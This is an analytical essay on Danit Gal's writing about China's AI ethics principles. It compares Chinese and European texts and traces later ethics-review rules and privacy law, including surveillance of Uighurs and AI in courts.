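# Danit Gal on China's approach to AI ethics and governance principles

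## Who is Danit Gal, and what was happening in China when she wrote?

Danit Gal is a technology ethics researcher who studied in Beijing and later advised the United Nations on AI. In 2019 and 2020 she published a series of texts on how Chinese ministries, companies and academics debate AI ethics. Her main text on China, the ten-page essay "China's Approach to AI Ethics", appeared in May 2020 in *The AI Powered State*, a collection on China's use of AI in public services published by Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Other contributors wrote about hospitals, schools, smart cities and the social credit system, and Gal used their cases to ask which ethical problems are unique to China and which occur everywhere. She also argued against the belief, which she thought common in the West, that China has no debate on AI ethics.

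### Principles and soft law

AI ethics principles are published statements of how people should build and use AI, and they usually have no legal force. Gal counted more than 40 sets of them in *AI Ethics 2.0* (2019), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, and found them "fairly identical". She lists their recurring terms as accountability, controllability, diversity, explainability, fairness, human-centricity, transparency, safety, security and sustainability.

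Such principles are a form of soft law, meaning norms that guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce. If a hospital's AI supplier leaks patient records, a regulator may be able to fine the supplier under a data protection statute, but not under a principle that AI should respect privacy. Soft law can still have effects, since a company may copy a principle into its own rules, or a legislature may turn it into a statute. In her Nesta essay, Gal describes compliance with AI ethics as a field "still largely considered soft law".

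The Singapore commentary also shows what she wanted from documents of this kind. Her example was the principles just published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. They were abstract enough for many governments to agree on, and for the same reason vague enough for each to interpret in its own way. She warned that local readings of the same principle "can differ widely", though she thought different societies need different readings if AI is to benefit all of them. She worried that most sets of principles offered nothing concrete for when corporate profit, bias, poor technical literacy and the wish for convenience get in the way. She wanted governments to write the principles into local regulation and institutions to build technical tools for applying them. In her work on China, she likewise pays close attention to how "applied" a document is.

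### The 2017 AI plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan). Its best-known goal is to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021), in *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, point to a further aim, that China should become a driving force in defining ethical norms and standards for AI. The plan also calls for domestic laws, ethical norms and policies on AI by 2025, as noted in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, an analysis from MERICS, a German institute for research on China. Ethics entered official Chinese AI policy as one item in a national development strategy that also covers public services at length and gives AI a role in maintaining social stability.

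Gal writes that the plan "paved the path for a government-endorsed process" of debating and adopting ethics principles. On her account, ministries, businesses, universities and expert committees were already discussing the subject, and they then formalized those discussions and started new ones. Because a State Council document now listed ethical norms among its goals, ministries had grounds to back drafting committees and companies had a reason to be seen taking part. Nearly three years after the plan, Gal found these discussions taking place in government consultations, corporate meetings, academic forums and online conversations.

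The most visible products were the Beijing AI Principles, a draft Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline, and the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI, which all appeared in May and June 2019, each backed by a ministry. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) reviews guidelines from Chinese government bodies, research organisations and companies, along with projects to develop technology for governing AI. Around the same time, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues compared several large jurisdictions in *AI, Governance and Ethics* and judged ethics initiatives to be most developed in China and the European Union.

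### Gal's route to the subject

Gal is from Israel. She took a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute and learned Mandarin while there. She was on course for an Oxford doctorate in cybersecurity but left for the Yenching Academy, a postgraduate programme at Peking University. Costigan (2020) interviewed her about these years in *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China’s AI Development* for DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. Gal gave no dates for her studies, but she recalled 2016 as a good time to go into AI, "before the market exploded with hype", and she was at Peking University in 2017. Her Yenching thesis looked at the difficulties of bringing AI into a Chinese nursing home, according to the synopsis of the Young China Watchers podcast episode *AI Ethics With Danit Gal*.

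Before she left Beijing, she was also international strategic adviser to the iCenter at Tsinghua University, according to her profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which gives no dates. She told Costigan that she "was involved with Tencent from the start", but named neither a title nor a year. Her institutional biographies don't mention the company, which owns the messaging service WeChat, so the remark could refer to a job, a consultancy or something looser. The link is relevant because Tencent's chief executive submitted a proposal on AI ethics during China's annual political meetings in March 2019, and her Nesta essay cites it as evidence of corporate interest.

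By June 2019 Gal was a project assistant professor at Keio University's Cyber Civilization Research Center in Tokyo. She had left by May 2020, when Nesta introduced her as technology adviser to the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. According to her profile on the OECD's AI site, *Danit Gal*, she also led the work on AI under the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The UN post seems to have ended by April 2021, since *AI Principles to Practice* (Ema, Gal and colleagues, 2021), a Japanese report to which she contributed a chapter on Japan, lists her only under Cambridge. She was already a fellow at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre while at Keio, and she still held a Cambridge fellowship in 2022.

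Throughout her time at Keio and into 2020, she chaired P7009, a project at the engineers' association IEEE to write a technical standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A fail-safe machine stops, or falls back to something harmless, when part of it breaks down. Later profiles list her as vice chair. The project was an attempt to turn a word like "safety" into instructions for engineers, which is the kind of work she called for in her Singapore commentary, though it had no special connection with China. She told Costigan that standards are a "tried-and-tested path", though a slow one at the international level.

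Gal also sat on the executive committee of the AI4SDGs Cooperation Network at the Beijing Academy of AI, which drafted the Beijing AI Principles, the first document her Nesta essay discusses. (The SDGs are the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.) The seat is listed in her undated profile at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. She may well have taken it up after she wrote the essay, since the profile lists her UN post as past and her biography of May 2020 does not mention the seat. In that case it was no conflict of interest at the time, but it does show that she was close to the institution whose work she had described favourably.

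Gal spoke Chinese and had affiliations with both Peking and Tsinghua universities, advantages that most foreign commentators on Chinese AI lacked. She called the affiliations "a valuable asset" for reaching companies, including Baidu and Alibaba. She could also see things firsthand, and on the podcast ChinaEconTalk she described visiting Longquan Monastery in Beijing, where the monks keep a robot monk named Xian'er. When she asked the robot who its master was, it answered that the data was. The monks immediately protested that they gave it the data. The story bears on a question she was writing about at the time, whether people regard such machines as tools or as partners.

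But the people she knew best worked in companies and universities, and some belonged to the circles that produced the principles. They could explain what the drafters meant, but were less likely to tell her how the police use AI. Costigan's feature has interviews with both Gal and Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, who reads government documents and the social media accounts of Chinese police forces and technology companies. Wang talks about mass surveillance in Xinjiang, while Gal talks about Buddhism, robots and the intentions of Chinese researchers. Both knew China well, but I suspect nobody could have guessed the content of one interview from the other.

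### Her texts and talks on China

Apart from the Singapore commentary, which is about AI principles in general, her public work touching on China consists of these items:

- June 2019: "Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics: East Asia", a chapter that she posted on the preprint site SSRN and that the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* carried in 2020. It places South Korea, China and Japan on a tool-partner spectrum, her scale for whether a society treats AI and robots as instruments or as companions.
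- Around summer 2019: the ChinaEconTalk episode (the podcast is now ChinaTalk), on AI in the three countries, "female" virtual assistants and technology ties between China and Israel.
- Undated, probably 2019 or 2020: the Young China Watchers episode, on national culture and AI governance in China.
- January 2020: the DigiChina interview, on her path into the field and on cultural attitudes to AI in East Asia.
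- April 2020: "Localizing AI Ethics and Governance in East Asia", a short article on how the region adapts AI ethics to local conditions. It belongs to a Shanghai institute's review of the year 2019, which Lanteigne (2020), in *Research summary*, describes as 44 short articles by 50 experts.
- May 2020: the Nesta essay.
- 2022: a talk at International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop*, on shared values and cooperation between countries. One of its two chairs was Yi Zeng, a drafter of the Beijing AI Principles whom she quotes in the Nesta essay.

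Sources disagree about whether Gal was the sole author of the East Asia chapter in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*. ChinaEconTalk calls her its "coauthor", but the chapter's SSRN record (Gal, 2019) lists only her, as does Heath (2020), who summarised the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. "Coauthor" therefore appears to be a mistake.

Web searches for Gal's name found no statement by her on China from 2023 to 2026. Her written account of the country therefore predates ChatGPT and China's rules on generative AI, and it is unknown whether she would revise it.

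### The three claims of the Nesta essay

Gal disputes the view that China lacks a debate on AI ethics. She writes that existing Chinese principles "largely align with global ones" and that the Chinese discussions have an unprecedented degree of government support. She also says China is already investigating how to put the principles into practice, both technically and socially, by exploring how they interact with its cultural heritage.

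## What does she find in China's AI principles of 2019?

Gal bases her claim that Chinese principles match global ones mainly on the three documents from May and June 2019, though she also finds something distinctive in each.

### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of AI, with backing from the Ministry of Science and Technology, released its principles on 25 May together with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019).

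The fifteen principles are each a few sentences long at most. Developers should respect human privacy, dignity, freedom and rights, and control the risks of their systems. The people a system affects should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data. Policymakers should be cautious about applications that threaten many jobs, and should encourage research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds humans in every area.

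In the Nesta essay, Gal calls this approach "applied" because the drafters set out goals, norms and best practices for people who develop, use and govern AI. She also calls the long-term outlook unique among global principles. This is an overstatement, because the Asilomar AI Principles, published in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, have a section on longer-term issues, including superintelligence. The Beijing principles are also "applied" only in a relative sense, since they include no deadlines and don't assign anyone to check whether developers have controlled the risks.

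### The Joint Pledge

The draft Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline followed on 31 May. Gal credits it to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but it formally came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the academy and other institutions had launched in 2017. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge describes the alliance as apparently "pseudo-official". The alliance had more than 250 regular members and 29 vice-chairs, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

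The draft has 18 articles. Signatories would promise to uphold human freedom and dignity, ensure that people can promptly take over from an AI system, and test algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religion. They would also retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI and "strive to break data islands and platform monopolies", a surprising promise for Alibaba and Tencent to make.

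Gal singles out Article 10, which she calls unique both in China and in the world. It would commit signatories to "implement ethical reviews" and to build up "industry supervision mechanisms". In an ethics review, a committee examines a project and can require changes or refuse approval. Gal argues that reviews and supervision would make enforcement much stronger in a field of soft law, "in the event that this joint pledge materialises".

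Article 10 is only two sentences long and does not specify who sits on the committee, which projects it must review or what happens to a company that ignores it. According to New America, it was also unclear whether all the alliance's members would sign. The idea was not new, since the guidelines that the EU's expert group on AI published in April 2019 include a checklist question about whether companies have considered an ethical review board for AI. It was more unusual for an industry body backed by a ministry to propose reviews for a whole sector.

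### The Governance Principles

On 17 June an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI. The ministry had set up the committee in March, with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University as chair. Its six other members included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one person each from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii, according to New America's *Translation* (2019) of the principles.

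The first of the eight principles is harmony and friendliness. The others call for AI that is fair, inclusive, safe, controllable and respectful of privacy, and for shared responsibility, open collaboration and agile governance. Agile governance means that regulators should look for risks and adjust their methods as the technology develops. The most concrete principle is respect for privacy, under which people have a "right to know and right to choose" and should be able to revoke permission to use their data.

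Gal singles out the phrase "human-machine harmony" in the first principle. She writes that most AI ethics documents are human-centred, whereas this one takes a "holistic approach" to how humans and AI shape each other. She reads a lot into a phrase that occurs only once and is not defined, and the committee also wants AI to be controllable.

### Company proposals and a planned committee

The chief executives of Baidu and Tencent submitted proposals for AI ethics rules at the political meetings of March 2019, before any of these documents appeared. Robin Li of Baidu wanted China to share its own wisdom with the AI ethics community abroad. Pony Ma of Tencent focused on the uses and effects of AI in society, in one of seven proposals he made that year. Gal presents the two executives' proposals as efforts to align with the developing discussion. The companies may also have wanted to help write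 the rules, and as vice-chairs of the alliance behind the Joint Pledge they were well placed to do so.

She also mentions the Professional Committee on AI Ethics of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, which was still under discussion. Its leader, Chen Xiaoping, said in an interview that he wanted ethical guidelines and "a set of operating mechanisms" to put them into practice. This was close to Gal's view that principles need procedures.

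### Do the contents match principles elsewhere?

Gal asserts that the Chinese principles match foreign ones but doesn't compare the texts. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares the Governance Principles with the seven requirements of the EU's expert group. Both lists cover fairness, robustness, privacy, safety and transparency, but Fung and Etienne argue that similar words can have different meanings and serve different goals.

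On their reading, the European group wanted to protect individuals from specific harms, while the Chinese committee wanted to point developers toward improving society. Under fairness, the Europeans list gender, ethnicity and disability, and the Chinese write about regional disparities and upgrading all industries. European privacy principles protect people from both companies and the state, but the Chinese ones protect them only from companies and malicious third parties. The verbs also differ, in that European developers "must" be fair, while Chinese developers should "promote" and "continuously improve".

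Some of these contrasts are weaker than they seem. The Joint Pledge lists race, gender and religion, the kind of list that Fung and Etienne find typical of Europe. They quote a Chinese commitment to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible", but New America's translation has no such qualifier. The EU guidelines of 2019 use the word "must", but they were no more enforceable than the Chinese principles. The difference over redress is clearer. The EU group wanted people to be able to contest a decision made with AI. Neither the Joint Pledge nor the Governance Principles offers a way to do so, although both sets of drafters wanted it to be clear who is responsible for harm.

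Gal's description of AI principles documents as "fairly identical" fits their headings better than their details. In his November 2020 slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Yi Zeng counted at least 76 sets of AI principles worldwide, and none covered more than 70% of the detailed topics he was tracking.

Academic writing allows another comparison. For *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, Jiang (2025) collected 1,442 journal articles on AI ethics from 2015 to 2024, 844 by authors at Chinese institutions and 598 by authors at EU institutions. Jiang used the language model GPT-4o-mini to mark which topics from a fixed list each article discussed, then corrected its results against 78 articles labelled by hand.

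In the earlier studies that Jiang reviewed, Chinese and European scholars mostly raised the same issues, including privacy, fairness, transparency, security and job losses. Chinese scholars had their own concerns about the misuse of algorithms and uncontrollable AI, and favoured openness, harmony and long-term planning as remedies. European scholars wrote more about sustainability, malicious use and diversity, and favoured human oversight. The Chinese remedies closely resemble headings in the Beijing AI Principles, perhaps because academics helped write them.

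This supports Gal on subject matter. But counting topics cannot rebut Fung and Etienne, because an article on privacy is counted the same way whether its author is worried about Tencent or the police. Gal's claim is weaker on what a principle obliges people to do and whom it protects them from.

### Harmony and "optimising symbiosis"

Gal makes one exception to the general match, for the concept of harmony (和, *he*). She interviewed Yi Zeng, one of the drafters of the Beijing AI Principles, on 14 March 2019, ten weeks before their release. He said that the phrase "optimising symbiosis" in the document refers to the principle of harmony in Chinese philosophy, by which all life forms evolve in harmony rather than competition. He considered this especially relevant to how humans and machines interact.

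In the published text, the phrase has a more diplomatic use, in a principle on cooperation in AI governance under which organisations and countries should share experience and avoid a harmful race. Zeng's own Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which Gal discusses in her East Asia chapter, go much further. They call for mutual respect, empathy and altruism between humans and AI, including privacy for AI and no human bias against machines.

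Zeng also sat on the committee that wrote the Governance Principles, so harmony between humans and machines is part of the thinking behind two documents he worked on. The Joint Pledge, by contrast, never mentions harmony and aims to keep AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position". The idea may be prominent partly because of one researcher's persistence. The word also has a political history. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) notes that President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004.

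Gal writes that harmony "as applied to ethics is unique to China". She cites a 2008 paper by the philosopher Chenyang Li, *The Ideal of Harmony in Ancient Chinese and Greek Philosophy*, but it does not support her claim.

Li traces the Chinese word for harmony to the mixing of sounds and flavours. Yan Ying, a minister who died around 500 BCE, compared harmony to making soup. The cook needs water, fire, vinegar, salt and plum, and corrects whatever is too strong or too weak. Harmony in this sense is a continuing process in which different and even opposed things balance each other, with no fixed order they must fit into.

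Li finds a "remarkable resemblance" between how the idea developed in China and in Greece. Heraclitus thought that harmony consists of opposing tension, like that of a bow or a lyre, which is close to the Chinese view. The Pythagoreans and Plato differed from that view. The Pythagoreans equated harmony with fixed numerical ratios, and Plato wanted the soul to conform to an existing order, with reason in command and the appetites in check. But Plato also thought a person is just when the parts of the soul are in harmony, so the Greeks did apply the concept to ethics.

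Li's paper supports a narrower claim, that the main early Chinese schools imagined harmony without a pre-set order. This doesn't hold for all of Chinese philosophy, since Mozi thought that people must share the same ideas to live in harmony, and Li believes that later Neo-Confucians largely lost the open conception. The official AI documents are arguably closer to Plato's idea of harmony than to the early Chinese one, because requiring humans to always control machines fixes the order in advance.

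Other scholars find the idea of harmony in still more cultures. Zeng compares Confucian harmony with the Japanese *wa*, which is written with the same character, and with the African philosophy of Ubuntu. Li and Düring (2020), in *Harmony*, add the Anishinaabe tradition of North America and point to the symbol of harmony on the South Korean flag.

### Tools and partners

Gal's own work on Japan also counts against the claim. She told Costigan that Google Maps is a pure tool on her tool-partner spectrum because people use it only for its function. AI moves toward the partner end when it sounds human, looks human or has some other human attribute. Gal is concerned about products that companies intend as tools but design with a partner's traits, a problem she calls the Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox.

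Gal writes in the abstract of her chapter that Chinese policy is heading toward guidelines for AI as a tool, while local practices and culture experiment with "physical and spiritual partnership". Xian'er, a robot monk she met in Beijing, has more than a million followers on social media. XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot modelled on a teenage girl, had over 660 million users, many of whom saw it as a friend or love interest. Chinese films have featured robot lovers since the 1990s. Gal links some of this openness to AI as a partner to the Buddhist belief that everything, living or not, can reach enlightenment.

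She is less clear about where this puts China as a whole. Heath's summary of the chapter puts China in the tool range, near South Korea, especially for government and companies. Yet Gal told Costigan that China is "in the middle of that spectrum". Both can be true if the first placement describes policy and the second describes society, but then a single position on the spectrum tells us little about China, because its ministries and monasteries are so far apart on it.

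Japan is at the partner end. Its government promotes co-existence and co-development with AI under the name Society 5.0, and Gal adds that Shinto beliefs allow spirits to dwell in objects. Her Nesta essay treats the vision of humans and machines developing together as distinctively Chinese, but by her own account it is at least as strong in Japan. She could still say that Chinese drafters were unusual in writing "human-machine harmony" into official AI principles.

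### From principles to ethics reviews

Gal conceded in 2020 that harmony had "not yet moved beyond discussions", and she expected "further progress from principles to action". That progress came, but ethics review was the part of the 2019 documents that became a legal duty.

The committee behind the Governance Principles first issued more soft law, the Ethical Norms of 2021. Di Toro reports that the norms set six basic requirements, and that the committee again called for harmony between humans and computers while insisting that humans are "the ultimately responsible entities". The norms cover management, research and development, supply and use, according to *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, a translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

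Binding rules came in 2023, with measures on ethics reviews for science and technology in general. The ministries adopted them on 7 September and published them on 8 October, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Rules specifically for AI followed on 2 April 2026. "Trial" in the titles means that the ministries expect to revise the measures, but compliance is still mandatory.

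| Text | Issued by | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles (2019) and Ethical Norms (2021) | Expert committee under the science ministry | None |
| Science and technology ethics review measures (2023) | Science ministry and nine other bodies | Binding on universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies; those doing ethically sensitive work in fields such as medicine and AI need a review committee |
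| Amended Cybersecurity Law (in force January 2026) | Standing Committee of the legislature | Binding, but its article on AI gives tasks to the state, such as improving ethics norms and monitoring risks |
| AI ethics review measures (2026) | Industry ministry and nine other bodies | Binding on universities, research institutes, healthcare providers and companies |

The 2026 measures require these organisations to set up ethics compliance systems for AI research and development, according to MLex's *China rolls out first comprehensive AI ethics framework with review rules* (2026). Under the 2025 draft, they could form their own review committee or outsource the work, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. Reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, and examine details such as how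 developers selected their training data, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). These criteria resemble the EU's, and Xinhua's list does not include harmony.

The ministries treat some kinds of work as especially sensitive, including systems that fuse humans with machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, mental state or health (Zhu, 2026, *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*). The draft also provided for follow-up reviews every 12 or 6 months and emergency reviews within 72 hours, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*.

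Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces the 2026 measures to a general policy on research ethics from 2022, which treats AI alongside the life sciences, and not to Article 10 of the Joint Pledge. The ministry behind the pledge did, however, lead the work on the measures. The alliance that drafted the pledge kept to voluntary promises. In December 2024 it published safety commitments on matters such as model testing and data protection, with Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

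Gal was therefore right to pay attention to ethics reviews, even if the pledge had little to do with their later success. The reviews still depend heavily on self-discipline, because each institution is primarily responsible for reviewing its own work. MLex's list of organisations bound by the 2026 measures does not include the police or other government departments that use AI.

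## Which problems with AI in public services does she see as peculiar to China?

In the second half of her essay, Gal identifies the ethical problems in each of the four public services covered by the Nesta collection and asks whether they occur only in China. She nearly always concludes that other countries have the same problems, but that China has them on a larger scale.

### Healthcare and education

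Gal's first concern is privacy, because AI in Chinese healthcare depends on near-constant collection of data from more than 1.4 billion people. She cites leaks of medical records that affected tens of millions of patients. Healthcare accounted for 60% of the data breaches reported in China in 2017 and 2018, according to MERICS. Gal sees no clear difference between Chinese and Western approaches to the problem, except that she considers China more proactive in passing laws and punishing violators. She doesn't compare enforcement records to support this.

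Her second concern is bias, and both of Gal's examples are foreign products that worked poorly for Chinese people. IBM trained Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, on Western data, and some of its recommendations did not suit Chinese patients. iPhones failed to tell Chinese faces apart. She writes that bias is a fairly new topic in Chinese debate because the population is "largely homogenous", and that developers there have worked more on differences in dialect. This description omits the country's ethnic minorities, whom she mentions on the next page as targets of racial profiling.

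In 2021 MERICS also noted that hospital ethics committees had no authority over technology companies, which developed most medical AI. The ethics review measures of 2023 and 2026 have narrowed this gap because they bind companies as well as hospitals.

Some AI teaching systems record pupils' facial expressions to judge how they respond to a lesson. Gal expected an amended law on the protection of minors to deal with part of the privacy problem, and she judged the government's approach to be in line with efforts elsewhere. The national privacy law that took effect in November 2021 classifies data on children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to handle it, according to DigiChina's translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The law did not end facial recognition in schools. Global Times' *China issues measures for safe application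 of facial recognition technology* reports that a 2025 article on the website of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, still listed classroom attendance among the technology's growing uses.

The other problem in education is access. Rural schools have less of the technology and lack teachers who can cover what the software leaves out. Many countries have this divide, but Gal thinks China stands out for the scale of its ambition. She expects other developing countries to adopt what it is testing now. The argument from scale is strongest here, because a product that fails village schools in China may well fail them elsewhere for the same reasons. The collection's editor, Hessy Elliott, adds that private companies lead development of these tools, so often only wealthier families can use them.

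### Smart cities and social credit

Gal writes that about half of the smart cities being developed worldwide are in China. Residents have their faces scanned to board the subway, sort their rubbish and get toilet paper in public toilets. In her view this "establishes a culture of pervasive monitoring of citizens", a much harsher judgement than any she makes about hospitals or schools. She also mentions racial profiling in Xinjiang, the northwestern region where most Uighurs live, but notes that many other countries use facial recognition for the same purpose. She says China differs from them in "the magnitude and scope of operations".

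Social credit is a loose group of schemes meant to encourage people and companies to keep their obligations. Authorities collect and share records such as fines, court orders and professional licences. Gal worries that linking data across government departments and companies creates more places from which it can leak. She also worries that citizens with low scores will struggle to appeal because the scores are opaque. She compares the methods to ones already used in the United States and finds only the scale of the government's involvement unique.

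She also describes the scores as "still largely voluntary". That fits some cities' schemes, which offer benefits to residents with good credit, but not the national blacklists, which penalise people who defy court judgments and which the Nesta collection also covers as part of social credit. Being blacklisted without explanation does more harm than missing a discount.

### Which court did Alibaba help to build?

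Gal finds a problem truly unique to China in the Shanghai smart courts that Eugeniu Han, another contributor, describes. She writes, without giving a source, that Alibaba is both "the defendant in most cases" and a co-creator of the courts. She appears to have the wrong court. The court technology in Han's essay is System 206, which the Shanghai High People's Court developed for criminal cases with iFlytek, a speech recognition company. His essay describes Alibaba as the leader of City Brain, a traffic management system in Hangzhou. Gal may have merged his two examples or had a third project in mind.

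Her description fits the Hangzhou Internet Court, which opened in August 2017 in Alibaba's home city to hear disputes over online shopping, loans and copyright. Nearly seven in ten of its upcoming trials concerned Alibaba or its affiliates, according to Caixin Global's *In a First in China, a Court Will Handle Proceedings* (2017). People who filed cases online had to prove their identity through Alipay, Alibaba's payment service, and Alibaba Cloud provided the encryption, according to Legal Futures' *China launches pioneering online court to deal with internet-related disputes*. The court has also used Alibaba software that analyses disputes over online purchases and recommends a judgment. The source for this is weak, a repost of a company text titled BestHub's *Can AI Serve as an Assistant Judge?*

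Alibaba was plausibly the defendant in most of these trials, though Caixin's count does not show this. As the lawyer Sara Xia noted at the time, plaintiffs in China generally have to sue where the defendant is based. Xia also asked what would stop Alibaba from taking the litigation data. Gal's worry about a conflict of interest is therefore reasonable for Hangzhou.

Because of the mix-up, however, she omits what is most troubling about Shanghai's system. Defendants there face the state, whereas shoppers in Hangzhou face a company that supplies the court's technology. System 206 checks the evidence for contradictions and searches past cases to recommend a sentence. Han warns that defendants may be unable to test the data or the algorithm behind the recommendation. The software can also plot sentences on a graph to show which judges depart from the norm. Supervisors could use this to discipline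 biased judges, but also to identify those who are lenient in political cases.

Gal says, correctly, that AI in courts is not in itself unique to China. In *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, Chen and Li (2020) mention American courts that consider machine predictions of reoffending, a Brazilian system for finding legal materials, and Estonian plans for a robot judge to decide small claims. They also found that few countries have gone as far as China, where applicants filed more than half of the 933 legal technology patents of 2018. None of their foreign examples has a supplier that regularly appears before the court as a party, so Gal's narrower claim about Alibaba may be true.

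Chinese courts have since gone further in using AI. According to a blog at the University of Cologne, they have had an AI platform since December 2024 to help judges work more efficiently. Judges in Shenzhen use language models to help write decisions.

A more serious difficulty for Gal is that courts in different countries can use the same words for different problems. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compared AI policies for Chinese courts with those in the United States, Britain and Australia. In the three common law countries, transparency is supposed to let the parties contest a decision, while in China it lets supervisors see what judges are doing. The common law courts treat bias as a threat to individual rights, and the Chinese courts treat it as a threat to social harmony. System 206's graph of sentences is transparent in the Chinese sense, but the defendant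 may still not know how the software reached a recommendation. Lim and Akdemir concede that some will attribute these differences to legal tradition rather than politics, since common law trials are adversarial and Chinese ones are not. They reply that their argument is about the illusion of shared meaning, which matters most between systems this different.

### When is a bigger problem a different problem?

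Gal's formula works well for leaked medical records. A leak of fifty million records harms more people than a leak of fifty thousand, but the remedies, such as better security and fines, are the same everywhere. Training the system on patients like those it will be used to treat is also a standard remedy for Watson's bias.

Correcting algorithmic bias, the standard remedy, would make things worse in Xinjiang. MERICS reported in 2021 that at least one million Muslims were in detention camps there and that the authorities used AI to help monitor and control minorities. It linked Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk to the development of software for tracking minorities, while iFlytek provided speech recognition that helps police monitor conversations in minority languages. Several video surveillance projects elsewhere in China required the ability to detect Uighurs, and Alibaba developed software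 that could do so. MERICS wrote that the issue "goes much beyond algorithmic bias". If a system built to detect Uighurs often mistakes other people for them, engineers can fix the bias with better data, and the police will then single out Uighurs more effectively.

The main objection is that the state chose an ethnic group as its target and that people in the group have no realistic way to challenge the decision. A single town whose cameras alerted the police to every passing Uighur would be wrong for the same reason as a network across a whole region.

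Gal supports her claim about other countries with three press articles, whose headlines mention stadium surveillance, "racist software" and the "racist history" of facial recognition. These are real problems, but software that recognises black faces poorly is different from software that a government commissions to pick out a minority. To show that Xinjiang differs only in scale, she would have needed an example of another government commissioning such software.

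In Gal's defence, she was writing about public services and had not been asked to discuss Xinjiang's camps. AI is also only part of the repression there, since human officials still decide whom to label a terrorist. And comparison can stop Western readers from treating surveillance as a purely Chinese vice. Elliott makes that point in her introduction, noting that companies in the United States, France and Germany also sell surveillance technology around the world. But Elliott also calls parts of the Chinese government's use of AI "profoundly alarming" and names Xinjiang as the most disturbing case, while Gal gives it one sentence, in which China "came under fire".

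### Strict with companies

Gal's strongest criticism of China is that its privacy laws protect people from companies but "do not limit the government's access to and use of private data". She says China is "lagging behind other countries" in this respect. She also praises the authorities for being receptive to public opinion and for "sharp-toothed enforcement mechanisms" on personal data. She writes that services that break the rules face suspension or a ban.

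The two judgements are compatible if the praise applies only to companies, as her evidence suggests. She writes of "public services" that break the rules, but the press reports she cites on enforcement are about apps. A case against a company also supports her point about public opinion. In 2019 a visitor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over its facial recognition gates and won, though a wildlife park is easier to challenge than the Ministry of Public Security. According to MERICS, several cities have also introduced or considered restrictions on the technology.

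Oddly, Gal leaves this criticism out of her conclusion. She writes there that most of the ethical problems, and the government's ways of addressing them, are not unique to China, and she names harmony as the exception. But by her own account, the state's free access to data and the court that Alibaba helped to build are also differences. Either would have been a more important exception than harmony, which she says had not yet had any practical effect.

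### What the law says now

The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 changes the letter of her criticism. It expressly applies to state bodies, which may handle personal data only within their legal powers and only as far as their duties require. But the law treats them much more gently than companies:

| | Companies | State bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Needed, with exceptions such as fulfilling a contract | Not needed for carrying out statutory duties |
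| Telling people about the use of their data | Compulsory unless a law requires secrecy or makes notice unnecessary | Same exceptions, and also optional where notice would impede official duties |
| Penalty for violations | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue in grave cases | An order to correct the violation, and sanctions for the officials responsible |

The order may come from the offending body's own superiors. In January 2021, when the law was still a draft, DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021) called the limits on state bodies "largely aspirational". It noted that citizens seldom win cases against government agencies, courts are reluctant to take up national security matters, and remedies against courts and legislatures are weaker still. The draft also barred state bodies from passing personal data to one another without consent or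 legal authorisation. The final law's section on state bodies omits this ban, so such transfers fall under general rules with broad exceptions for official duties.

Gal could no longer write that Chinese privacy law places no limits on the government, but she could still write that the limits are weak, which is most of what she meant about the police. The law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places where public security requires them, as long as signs warn people. Operators may not use the images for anything else without separate consent. These rules should restrain the toilet paper dispensers more than the police, because the dispensers are hard to justify on public security grounds.

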